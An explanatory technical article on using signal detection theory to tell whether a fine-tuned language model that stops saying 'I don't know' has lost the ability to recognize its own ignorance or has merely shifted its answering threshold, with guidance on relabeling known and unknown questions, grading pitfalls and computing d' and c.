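# Separating lost uncertainty discrimination from a shifted answering threshold after fine-tuning

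## The problem: a fine-tuned model that no longer says "I don't know"

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text piece by piece. Developers train the model further to make a chat assistant, and companies that adopt the assistant often train it again on their own material, such as contracts or medical questions. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT often has the side effect that the model makes up answers to questions outside its knowledge, where it previously replied "I don't know" or something similar.

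The model may have stopped saying "I don't know" for either of two reasons. It may have become worse at telling the questions it can answer from those it can't, or it may still tell them apart well but now answer at lower confidence. The two faults look much the same from the outside. Psychologists faced this problem with human observers decades ago, and they developed most of the tools for separating the two.

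*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". The researchers first checked that the models admitted ignorance on such questions. They then fine-tuned each model on PISTOL, a set of 20 made-up contracts between made-up companies, with 20 question-answer pairs per contract. All 400 questions have answers. Both models learned the answers perfectly, but their score for admitting ignorance on the 187 questions was 0.000, whether a program searched the replies for stock phrases or human judges read them.

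Shen and colleagues asked Llama the same questions before and after fine-tuning. One was about the warranty period in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, which was not among the contracts used for training. The original model said the names "appear to be fictional or randomly generated", while the fine-tuned model replied "5." Another question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before that date. The original model said it had no information, while the fine-tuned model answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

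The question about ftszeqohwq is unanswerable for anyone, because the sport does not exist. The question about Farrell has an answer, but this model never encountered it, so the question is unknown. An unknown question is one that a given checkpoint (a saved state of a model at some point in its training) cannot answer correctly by a stated test, and a known question is one that it can. To decline is to reply "I don't know" or otherwise give no answer.

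*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess instead of admitting ignorance. None of the 400 contract questions gave Llama or Qwen an example of declining. This explains where the behavior came from, but not what changed in the model. It could have learned to always answer. It could also have learned that strings like "Kbyymf" are ordinary company names, and so have lost a cue it used to recognize invented things. The second change is probably not the full explanation, since Shen and colleagues got the same score of zero after fine-tuning on questions about real news events.

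### Four explanations

A fall in the rate of declining has at least four possible explanations.

1. Lost discrimination. The model has become worse at telling known from unknown questions. Unknown questions now look to it much like known ones, so it answers them.
2. A moved threshold. The model separates the questions as well as before, but it needs stronger evidence of its own ignorance before it declines.
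3. Changed knowledge. Training taught the model some facts and perhaps disturbed others, so different questions are now unknown.
4. A disconnected readout. The model still represents the difference between known and unknown questions internally, but the step that turns this representation into a reply no longer uses it.

Suppose a model declined 300 questions from a list of ordinary trivia before fine-tuning and declines 50 now. The count could have fallen because unknown questions have come to resemble known ones to the model, because the model requires more evidence before declining, or because its replies no longer depend on the evidence at all. The model may also have learned 250 of the answers, in which case nothing is wrong. The count alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and several may hold at once.

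Changed knowledge is the easiest explanation to overlook, because researchers tend to label questions as known or unknown once, with the original model, and then reuse the labels. Fine-tuning can also damage existing knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) linked learning new facts through fine-tuning to errors about facts the model already had. Changed knowledge cannot explain answers about the 187 invented things, since no set of contracts can teach a model the rules of a sport that does not exist. This is an advantage of unanswerable questions, but spotting a nonsense word is a different skill from noticing a gap in one's knowledge of real things, and a model could keep one and lose the other.

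*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a model's judgment as two steps. The model first encodes the relevant features of a text in its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while producing a reply, and then reads those states out into an answer. Either step can fail while the other works, and a disconnected readout is a failure of the second. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates self-knowledge, which is recognizing the limits of what one knows, from self-expression, which is conveying those limits faithfully.

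Researchers disagree about which explanation is right. Shen and colleagues interpret their case as lost discrimination inside the model. When they plotted its internal states, supported and unsupported questions were separate before fine-tuning and mixed together afterwards. Shi and colleagues studied much the same behavior in a related Llama model fine-tuned on a different question set, and concluded that fine-tuning preserves self-knowledge but breaks self-expression.

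Shen and colleagues also prove, under a mild smoothness assumption, that a model's tendency to decline unknown questions cannot fall far unless its final internal states for those questions move far. The proof does not show that the model has lost the distinction between known and unknown questions. If the states for both groups all moved the same way by the same amount, the model would decline less but the gap between the groups would stay the same, so only the answering threshold would have shifted.

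### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate discrimination from threshold. Radar researchers developed it in the early 1950s (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*). Psychologists such as Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green soon applied it to human decisions, especially in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception.

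A radar operator watches a noisy screen and has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft. Some aircraft produce weak blips and some patches of noise are bright, so no rule gets every case right. If missing a bomber is far worse than raising a needless alert, the operator should report fainter blips. Doing so catches more bombers and raises more false alerts, but it doesn't improve the operator's ability to tell aircraft from noise.

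A language model has to detect its own ignorance. Suppose each question produces some amount of evidence that the model does not know the answer. An unfamiliar name would raise the amount, and a single answer that is much more likely than the alternatives would lower it. We can plot this evidence on a horizontal axis, increasing to the right, and draw one curve for how often each amount occurs among known questions and another for unknown questions. In the simplest version of the theory, both are bell curves of the same width, with the curve for unknown questions further right. They overlap because some unknown questions look easy, such as one about an obscure detail of a famous person's life, and some known ones look strange.

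A vertical cut across the line separates the questions the model answers, on the left, from those it declines, on the right. Declining an unknown question is a hit, and declining a known one is a false alarm. The position of the cut is the answering threshold, and the distance between the two curves, in units of their width, is the discrimination, written d'.

Both rates are areas to the right of the same cut, so they move together. Moving the cut to the right makes the model decline fewer unknown questions and also fewer known ones, and moving it to the left raises both rates. The curves stay where they are, so their overlap does not change. If the curves are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width) and the cut lies midway between them, the model declines about 84% of unknown questions and 16% of known ones. Moving the cut one standard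 deviation to the right lowers these rates to 50% and about 2%, so the model invents far more answers even though its discrimination has not changed.

When discrimination is lost instead, the curve for unknown questions slides left towards the curve for known ones while the threshold stays put. The hit rate falls, but the false-alarm rate does not. Distinguishing lost discrimination from a shifted threshold therefore requires the false-alarm rate, which cannot be measured by a test made up only of questions the model ought to decline. The two rates together give both d' and the criterion c, a measure of the threshold.

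The other two explanations fit the picture less neatly. Changed knowledge moves questions from one curve to the other, so both curves will be wrong if they are drawn using the old labels. A disconnected readout requires two pictures, because the curves are still separate when drawn from the model's internal states but overlap when drawn from its replies. Replies alone therefore cannot distinguish a disconnected readout from lost discrimination.

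A model that never declines is the hardest case. Its cut lies so far to the right that neither curve reaches it, so it would never decline whether the curves were far apart or identical. The zeros in the opening case are an example. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a confidence signal, which is any graded number read from the model that should be higher when the model is right, such as the probability it assigns to its answer.

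The meaning of c's sign depends on which response a study counts as the signal. *AgentAbstain* (2026), on when AI agents should hold back from acting, counts holding back as the signal, so a positive c means that the model leans towards acting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts acting as the signal, so a positive c means that the model is cautious. The curves above count declining as the signal, so a positive c means that the model is readier to answer.

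### Judging the world and judging one's own answer

Psychologists distinguish between type 1 and type 2 tasks. In a type 1 task, a person decides something about the world, such as which city is the capital of Australia. In a type 2 task, they judge whether their own decision, such as "Canberra", was right. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain that type 1 analysis compares responses with the objective state of the world, while type 2 analysis compares confidence with whether the response was correct.

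Declining to answer doesn't quite fit either type. Like a type 2 judgment, it concerns the model's own knowledge, but there is no answer yet to judge. One can score it as a yes-or-no decision, with hits and false alarms, or make the model answer every question and see whether its confidence is higher when its answer is right.

The two levels also depend on each other, which matters when fine-tuning changes how much a model knows. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random between two options. Half the guesses are correct by luck, so no amount of self-insight could pick them out. In general, people seem to have better insight on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if their capacity for insight is the same. A measure called meta-d' is designed to correct for this in tasks with two possible answers.

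Confidence can be good or bad in two respects. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success: a well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%. Discrimination, applied to confidence, is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. (Names vary. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, use "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination.)

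Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses two imaginary models to show how much calibration can differ from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint of which answers to distrust. The other reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time. Its average confidence is 88%, well above its accuracy, so a calibration score would rank it below the constant model. Yet a user who discarded every answer below 80% confidence would keep all of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. With the constant model, any such cutoff would keep every answer or none.

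Poor calibration of this sort is fairly easy to fix by relabeling the confidence levels to match the success rates. Relabeling cannot help the constant model, which gives every answer, right or wrong, the same confidence level.

### What depends on the diagnosis

If SFT only moved the model's threshold for declining to answer, a different instruction or a rule that withholds answers below a certain confidence can easily move it back. No threshold can recover lost discrimination. If the confidence curves for known and unknown questions have merged completely, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so a model that declines 80% of unknown questions also declines 80% of known ones. The missing information has to come from more training, an earlier checkpoint or outside the model.

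If the readout no longer reflects what the model knows, the information is still in the model and the repair can be narrower. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that many existing remedies do more than they need to, because they assume the model's self-knowledge is gone and retrain the whole model on large datasets. Where the model's knowledge has improved, it may need no repair, only new labels.

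Mistaking one problem for the other leads to the wrong fix. If a model has lost discrimination and a team only resets its threshold, the model will decline many questions it could have answered and still make up answers to others. If the threshold had merely moved and the team retrains the model, the team pays for data it did not need. When the new data contain too many examples of declining, the retrained model may well also decline questions it could answer correctly.

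## Deciding which questions the model knows, before and after training

To measure hits and false alarms, testers need one list of questions that the model should decline and another that it should answer. For the first list, they can write questions that nobody can answer, or they can test the model on ordinary factual questions and use the ones it gets wrong.

### Questions that nobody can answer

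The FalseQA test set consists of questions with false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) had twenty people write 2,365 of these questions and then edit each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, a request for software developed by Edison became a request for software developed by Bill Gates. The two versions look so alike that a model can't score well just by recognizing the style of a trick question.

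Two other sets cover a wider range of questions. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable, such as whether we are alone in the universe. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to write 3,437 questions for KUQ. Some are about the future ("What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"), others are too vague to answer ("What is the exact weight of a watermelon?"), and about 15% contain a false assumption.

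Labels like these hold for every model, since fine-tuning can't make an unanswerable question answerable. A tester can therefore ask the same questions before and after training without labeling them again. A few labels, however, depend on which models one is testing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of such sets, includes questions that count as unanswerable because the correct answer has changed since the models' training data ended. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists these stale questions as one of six types in the collection.

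The answerable questions in these sets need more care, because a model may not know the answers. Yin and colleagues and Amayuelas and colleagues took them from existing trivia and reading-comprehension sets, choosing the ones most similar to their unanswerable questions. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models trained on Wikipedia plausibly know the answers, but GPT-4, the best model they tested, got only 42.64% right. If GPT-4 had sensibly declined a question it got wrong, that would have been counted as a false alarm.

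False-premise questions test whether a model uses a fact it knows, whereas declining an ordinary unknown question requires noticing that a fact is missing. Hu and colleagues asked several models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 replied that they are, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it replied that they do not. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge they needed but did not use it to challenge the question. Fine-tuning on 256 false-premise questions was enough for models with over a billion parameters to spot such premises with more than 70% accuracy. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) treats FalseQA results as evidence about false premises only.

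Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could recognize faulty questions and questions beyond their own abilities. Each model could answer a question, reply that the question was faulty, or reply that the answer was beyond its abilities. The researchers counted a question as beyond a model if it was answerable but the model failed to answer it correctly. On questions of knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 out of 100 at recognizing faulty questions and 4.0 at recognizing its own gaps. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. The lower scores partly reflect models that declined but gave the wrong reason, so Qwen's 4.0 does not mean that it answered nearly everything it didn't know. The two scores were much closer for some models, such as GPT-4o (78.2 and 66.6), but a good score on faulty questions doesn't guarantee a good score on gaps in knowledge.

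Jung and Gonen (2026), by contrast, conclude in *PhantomBench* that invented things can stand in for rare ones. They asked models about invented things with plausible names, such as the "Battle for Wagner", and about real things that are rare or common in a large collection of web text. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, the rate of declining to answer about invented things correlated at 0.777 with the rate for rare things, but at only 0.306 with the rate for common things.

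However, these rates of declining depend on the threshold as well as on discrimination. A model that declines readily will decline many questions about both invented and rare things, and the models that were best at declining invented things also tended to decline more questions about existing ones. Most models rarely decline questions about common things, which leaves less room for a correlation there. A given model may also be able to answer questions about a rare thing correctly. The correlation is therefore useful for predicting how often a model will decline questions about obscure subjects, but it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

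### Labeling ordinary facts by sampling

For ordinary facts, the only way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. A single answer can mislead, because a model can guess correctly, or know the answer but give it in a format that the grader rejects (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *Purging the Gray Zone*). It's better to collect several answers, record the share that are right, called the correctness rate, and set a cut-off between known and unknown. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes ten answers to each open-ended question at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

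Gekhman and colleagues used a more thorough procedure in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), and later researchers have adopted it. They wrote ten different prompts for each question, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. With each prompt, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, or 170 answers per question in total. They then sorted the questions into four categories. The shares below are for Google's PaLM 2-S model on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and works.

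| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every temperature-zero answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some temperature-zero answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No temperature-zero answer is right, but some random ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
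| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The number of answers matters most for the Unknown label. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a question right on each independent try, it will fail all of ten tries about 82% of the time, but all of 170 tries only about 3% of the time. Whether such a question should count as known depends on the purpose. Gekhman and colleagues treat WeaklyKnown as a form of knowledge, because one right answer suggests that the model has some association with the fact. But someone who uses the model at temperature zero will always get a wrong answer to a WeaklyKnown question, so in a test of whether the model declines to answer, it makes more sense to count these questions as unknown or leave them out.

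*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) keeps only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and leaves out the categories in between. This gives cleaner labels but removes the hardest cases, so the model's discrimination will probably look better than it would in ordinary use.

The labeling prompt should also require an answer. If the model can decline, it may decline a question whose answer it knows, and the tester will then wrongly label that question unknown. The original checkpoint usually declines more, so this mistake would affect the "before" labels most.

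### How fine-tuning changes what the model knows

Labels made with the original model go out of date because fine-tuning adds some facts and damages others. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions it already knew. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, the Unknown examples did almost no harm.

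After 50 passes the model had learned all of the examples, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower the more new facts the training set contained. The researchers fitted a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy fell most when all of the training facts were new, dropping on HighlyKnown test questions from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. A tester who kept the labels from before training would still count all of those questions as known.

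Gekhman and colleagues call these errors hallucinations. Here they count as changed knowledge, because the model was answering all along and its answers got worse. They are not direct evidence about its answering threshold.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned several small open models, mainly a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They also tracked accuracy on a separate group of facts that the model knew firmly and did not train on. This accuracy reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed high.

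They considered three possible causes. Training might have taught the model to answer regardless of what it knows, the new facts might have used up limited storage, or they might have interfered with similar old facts. To test these, the researchers taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points, but with random codes it never fell by more than 4. This suggests interference, because the other two causes should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts whatever the places were called.

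The damage also increased as the invented names looked more like real ones. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of code and name, and 10.3 for realistic names. The four groups ranked in the same order by how similar the original model's internal states for them were to its states for real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a store of associations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity ρ between the model's internal states for the two names. After M new facts, the interference with an old fact depends on M times the average of ρ². The model forgets the old fact when the interference exceeds the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer. For random codes, ρ is small, so even a million of them do little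 damage.

This is good evidence that interference causes the wrong answers. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on known facts, not how often the model declined unknown ones, so a habit of answering could still explain why fine-tuned models stop declining. They also accept that some "forgotten" facts may still be in the model but harder to recall. Their two repairs, self-distillation and freezing part of the model, target this loss of facts.

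More ordinary training data causes similar damage. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, accuracy on facts outside the training data ended 7.4 points below its peak. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used made-up biographies to control exactly which facts a model had seen. When all the training facts of one type, such as what people had studied at university, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less on other types of fact and on real-world questions. Labels are therefore most likely to be wrong when the test questions resemble the training data, as they would if a company fine-tuned and tested a model on its own subject.

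Fine-tuning can also improve a model's knowledge when the training data contains no new facts. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct only on multiple-choice questions that it already answered well. Its correctness rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5, though the model will not have come to know all of these reliably. They were studying how to train models to decline questions, and they argue that if the training data still has "I don't know" as the target answer for a question the model can now answer, the model learns to decline questions it knows.

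### Comparing the two sets of labels

The remedy is to label every question twice, using the same procedure on each checkpoint. Suppose that 1,000 questions give these invented counts:

| | Known after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|
| **Known before** | 400 | 100 (forgotten) |
| **Unknown before** | 50 (learned) | 450 |

Suppose also that each checkpoint declines 80% of the questions it doesn't know and 10% of those it does, so neither discrimination nor threshold has changed. With the new labels, the fine-tuned model declines 440 of 550 unknown questions and 45 of 450 known ones, the same rates as before.

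The old labels make the model appear to have lost discrimination. The 500 questions labeled unknown include the 50 learned ones, and the model declines 365 of the 500, or 73%. The 500 labeled known include the 100 forgotten ones, and the model declines 120 of those 500, or 24%. The hit rate seems to have fallen and the false-alarm rate to have risen. Under the bell-curve picture, the distance between the two curves appears to have shrunk from 2.1 standard deviations to 1.3. However, most of the extra "false alarms" are questions that the model had forgotten and was right to decline.

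Researchers still score fine-tuned models with labels made before fine-tuning. An and colleagues, for example, score theirs by whether the initial model answered each question correctly. Their scoring table has no entry for a question that the initial model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right.

The cleanest comparison uses only the 400 questions the model knew both before and after training and the 450 it knew neither time. A change in how often it declines these can't be due to a change in which questions it knows. These questions tend to be the clearer cases, so discrimination will look somewhat better than it would on all 1,000, but this applies to both checkpoints. The forgotten and learned questions are worth reporting separately. The forgotten ones show whether the model declines questions it can no longer answer, and declining fewer of the learned ones is an improvement.

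Some questions will switch groups by chance, even if the model hasn't changed. A tester might sample ten answers to each question and label the question known when at least five are right. If the model gets a question right half the time, two rounds of labeling will then disagree about 47% of the time. Labeling the original checkpoint twice shows how many switches to expect from chance alone.

### Grading errors and answer length

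All of these labels depend on how the answers are graded, and an automatic grader can be more accurate for one checkpoint than for another. Cacioli found a large error of this kind and corrected it in July 2026. The study compared how informative four models' confidence was about whether their answers were right. Its scoring program accepted only answers that matched or nearly matched an approved one, so it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models were much wordier than others.

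Cacioli changed the program to accept any reply that contained an approved answer. Agreement with the human graders rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the measured accuracy of one model, Mistral, rose by 13.3 points. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. After the correction, the rank correlation was −0.80 on one question set and zero on the other. With only four models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.80 in either direction occurs by chance one time in three, so the corrected results give little support to the earlier finding.

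The same thing can easily happen with fine-tuning, which often changes the length of a model's answers. Suppose a model knows 60% of the questions in a test both before and after training, but switches from full-sentence answers to one-word answers. If the scoring program marks 53% of the correct long answers and 26% of the correct short ones wrong, measured accuracy will rise from 28% to 44%, and the model will seem to have learned facts it already knew.

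This would distort the measured discrimination too. If one graded answer decides each label, and the model declines 80% of unknown questions and 10% of known ones both before and after training, its hit rate will seem to rise from 49% to 60%. Training that made the answers longer would have the opposite effect, making the model seem to have forgotten facts and lost discrimination.

Prompts with short example answers help because they make both checkpoints more likely to reply in the same format. A better scoring program also helps, but Cacioli found that 18.4% of the answers rejected by the corrected program were right, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. The tester should therefore have people grade a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from both checkpoints. The tester should mix the answers together and hide which checkpoint produced each one and how the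 program scored it. With 200 rejected answers per checkpoint, an error rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the program makes clearly more mistakes on one checkpoint, the tester needs to fix the program and label both checkpoints again.

The graders should also check which replies count as declining. *AbstentionBench* counts even replies that express uncertainty or add caveats as declining, while An and colleagues count only replies that contain "I don't know". Under the narrower rule, a model that switched from "I don't know" to "I'm not sure" would appear to have stopped declining.

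## Computing discrimination and threshold from the model's decisions

Once each checkpoint has its own labels, its hit rate H and its false-alarm rate F are enough to estimate its discrimination and its threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z(p) gives the point on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have z built in. In Excel, d' is NORMSINV(H) − NORMSINV(F).

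Suppose a chat model declines 350 of 500 unknown questions and 100 of 500 known ones, so H is 0.70 and F is 0.20. Since z(0.70) is 0.524, the threshold lies 0.524 standard deviations to the left of the center of the unknown curve. Since z(0.20) is −0.842, it lies 0.842 to the right of the center of the known curve. The distance between the two centers, d', is therefore 1.37. The midpoint between them is 0.683 to the right of the known center, and the threshold is another 0.16 to the right of that. This last distance is c, and because it is positive, the model is slightly biased towards answering.

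### Models A and B

A company fine-tunes this model on two datasets, producing models A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each model also has 500 known and 500 unknown questions by its own labels.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions declined | 350 | 175 | 175 |
| Known questions declined | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
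| d' | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| c | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.61 |

Both models decline half as many unknown questions as before, so the difference between them shows only in their false-alarm rates. Model A separates known from unknown questions as well as the original did and only its threshold has moved, while Model B has lost two thirds of its discrimination.

Model B's c has also risen, but only because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moved left with the unknown curve. Model B's threshold is still 0.84 standard deviations above the center of the known curve, while model A's has moved from 0.84 to 1.75. When d' has changed, it's therefore worth checking F before concluding anything from c.

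Other measures of the threshold give conflicting results for model B. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, prefer c divided by d' when discrimination differs between conditions. That gives 0.12 for the original, 0.78 for model A and 1.34 for model B, so B seems to have shifted more than A. An older measure, β, is the ratio of the unknown curve's height to the known curve's height at the threshold. It is 1.24 for the original, 4.30 for A and 1.32 for B, so B seems to have hardly shifted. A's threshold rose by all of these measures.

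A higher c also doesn't show why a model has become more ready to answer. Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion includes every response bias, even one toward a particular word. They asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reworded the questions so that "No" meant using it. Twelve models leaned against using the tool under both wordings, but the other four had appeared to do so mostly because they were biased toward the word "No". Similarly, fine-tuning could raise c by making the words "I don't know" less likely, without changing how the model weighs its evidence.

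Some papers count a correct answer as the signal, which also reverses the sign of c. Under this convention, the original model would have a hit rate of 0.80 (known questions answered) and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 (unknown questions answered). Its d' would still be 1.37, but its c would be −0.16, and model A's would be −1.07. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) follows this convention, so its c values, roughly −2.9 to −1.4, describe models that lean strongly towards confidence. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which also reverses the sign of c. It is safest to recompute c from the two rates.

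### How common scores rate the two models

Papers on declining more often report simpler scores. For the three models they come out as follows:

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions declined | 45% | 19.5% | 27.5% |
| F1 for declining | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of the decision | 75% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| H minus F | 50 points | 31 points | 15 points |

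The share of questions declined falls further for model A than for model B, although B is the damaged model. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the precision, which here is the share of declined questions that were unknown. Model A's precision is 90% and model B's is 64%, but their low hit rates reduce both F1 scores to nearly the same value. Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the model declines an unknown question or answers a known one.

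Stanislaw and Todorov list H minus F, along with accuracy, among the scores that mix discrimination with threshold, even though H minus F subtracts the false alarms. For curves 1.37 apart, the difference is greatest, at about 50 points, when the threshold lies midway between them. The original model's threshold was already close to the midpoint, so any large move had to lower the score. If model A's threshold rose further, to a c of 2, it would decline 9.4% of unknown questions and 0.4% of known ones. The difference would then be 9 points, lower than model B's, even though model A's discrimination would still be intact.

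F1 and accuracy also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 questions are unknown and the models' rates stay the same. Accuracy is then 79% for the original model, 90% for model A and 75.5% for model B. F1 is 0.40, 0.41 and 0.22, respectively. The threshold shift that made model A look worse on the balanced test now makes it look better. The mix doesn't affect d' and c, because they are calculated from rates that are each measured on one kind of question.

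Dong and colleagues tested gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on requests, some of which required the model to call a tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of request) were 0.65 and 0.64, so the models discriminated about equally well. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most requests, including many where it shouldn't have. Their thresholds therefore needed opposite corrections.

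Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew each answer. Of three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash gave replies that matched its actual results most often (90.7% of the time), but it had the lowest d' (0.68). Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies matched 81.9% of the time, and it had the highest d' (0.95). The published figures imply that Gemini said it didn't know the answer for about 12% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 47% for Claude. Gemini's match rate was high because it got 92.7% of the questions right and nearly always said that it knew. Saying so every time would have raised its match rate to 92.7%.

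### Models that never decline

The formulas don't give finite values when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. After SFT both rates are often 0, which makes d' undefined (infinity minus infinity).

The usual remedy for rates of 0 or 1 is the log-linear correction. In each group, the tester adds 0.5 to the number of declined questions and 1 to the total number of questions, then computes the rates. Its advocates apply it to every model, even when no rate is 0 or 1, so that all checkpoints are treated the same. Another rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions used to compute the rate.

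Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules on simulated observers with known d', running 10,000 simulated experiments per setting. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true d' and always underestimated it, while the other rule could err in either direction. Both became less accurate as the threshold became more extreme. When the true d' was 1 and the simulated observer had a false-alarm rate of 95%, the other rule gave an average d' of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. By symmetry, the same errors would affect a model that declines 5% of unknown questions and 0.4% of known ones, which is quite typical after SFT.

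The corrected value also depends on the length of the test. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the log-linear correction to study how 13 models refuse unsafe requests. To save money, they gave three of the models only 28 to 30 requests. If 15 requests were safe and 15 unsafe, a model that made no mistakes would have a corrected d' of 3.7. With 500 of each, it would have a corrected d' of 6.2.

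For a model that never declines, the corrected values carry almost no information. With 500 questions of each kind, both corrected rates are 0.5/501, so d' is exactly 0 and c is 3.09. The d' of 0 results from using equal numbers of questions, so it doesn't show that the model has completely lost discrimination. With 187 unknown questions and 500 known ones, d' would be 0.30, even if the model still declined none of them.

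A model with the original's d' of 1.37 could easily also decline no questions. If its threshold were so high that it declined only one unknown question in a thousand, it would have about a 61% chance of declining none of 500 unknown questions, and it would almost never decline a known one.

d' is still hard to estimate when a model declines only a handful of questions. If a model declines 5 of 500 unknown questions and no known ones, the corrected d' is 0.80. If it also declines a single known question, d' drops to 0.46. A grader might have read that one reply either way, yet it lowers the estimate from moderate discrimination to model B's level.

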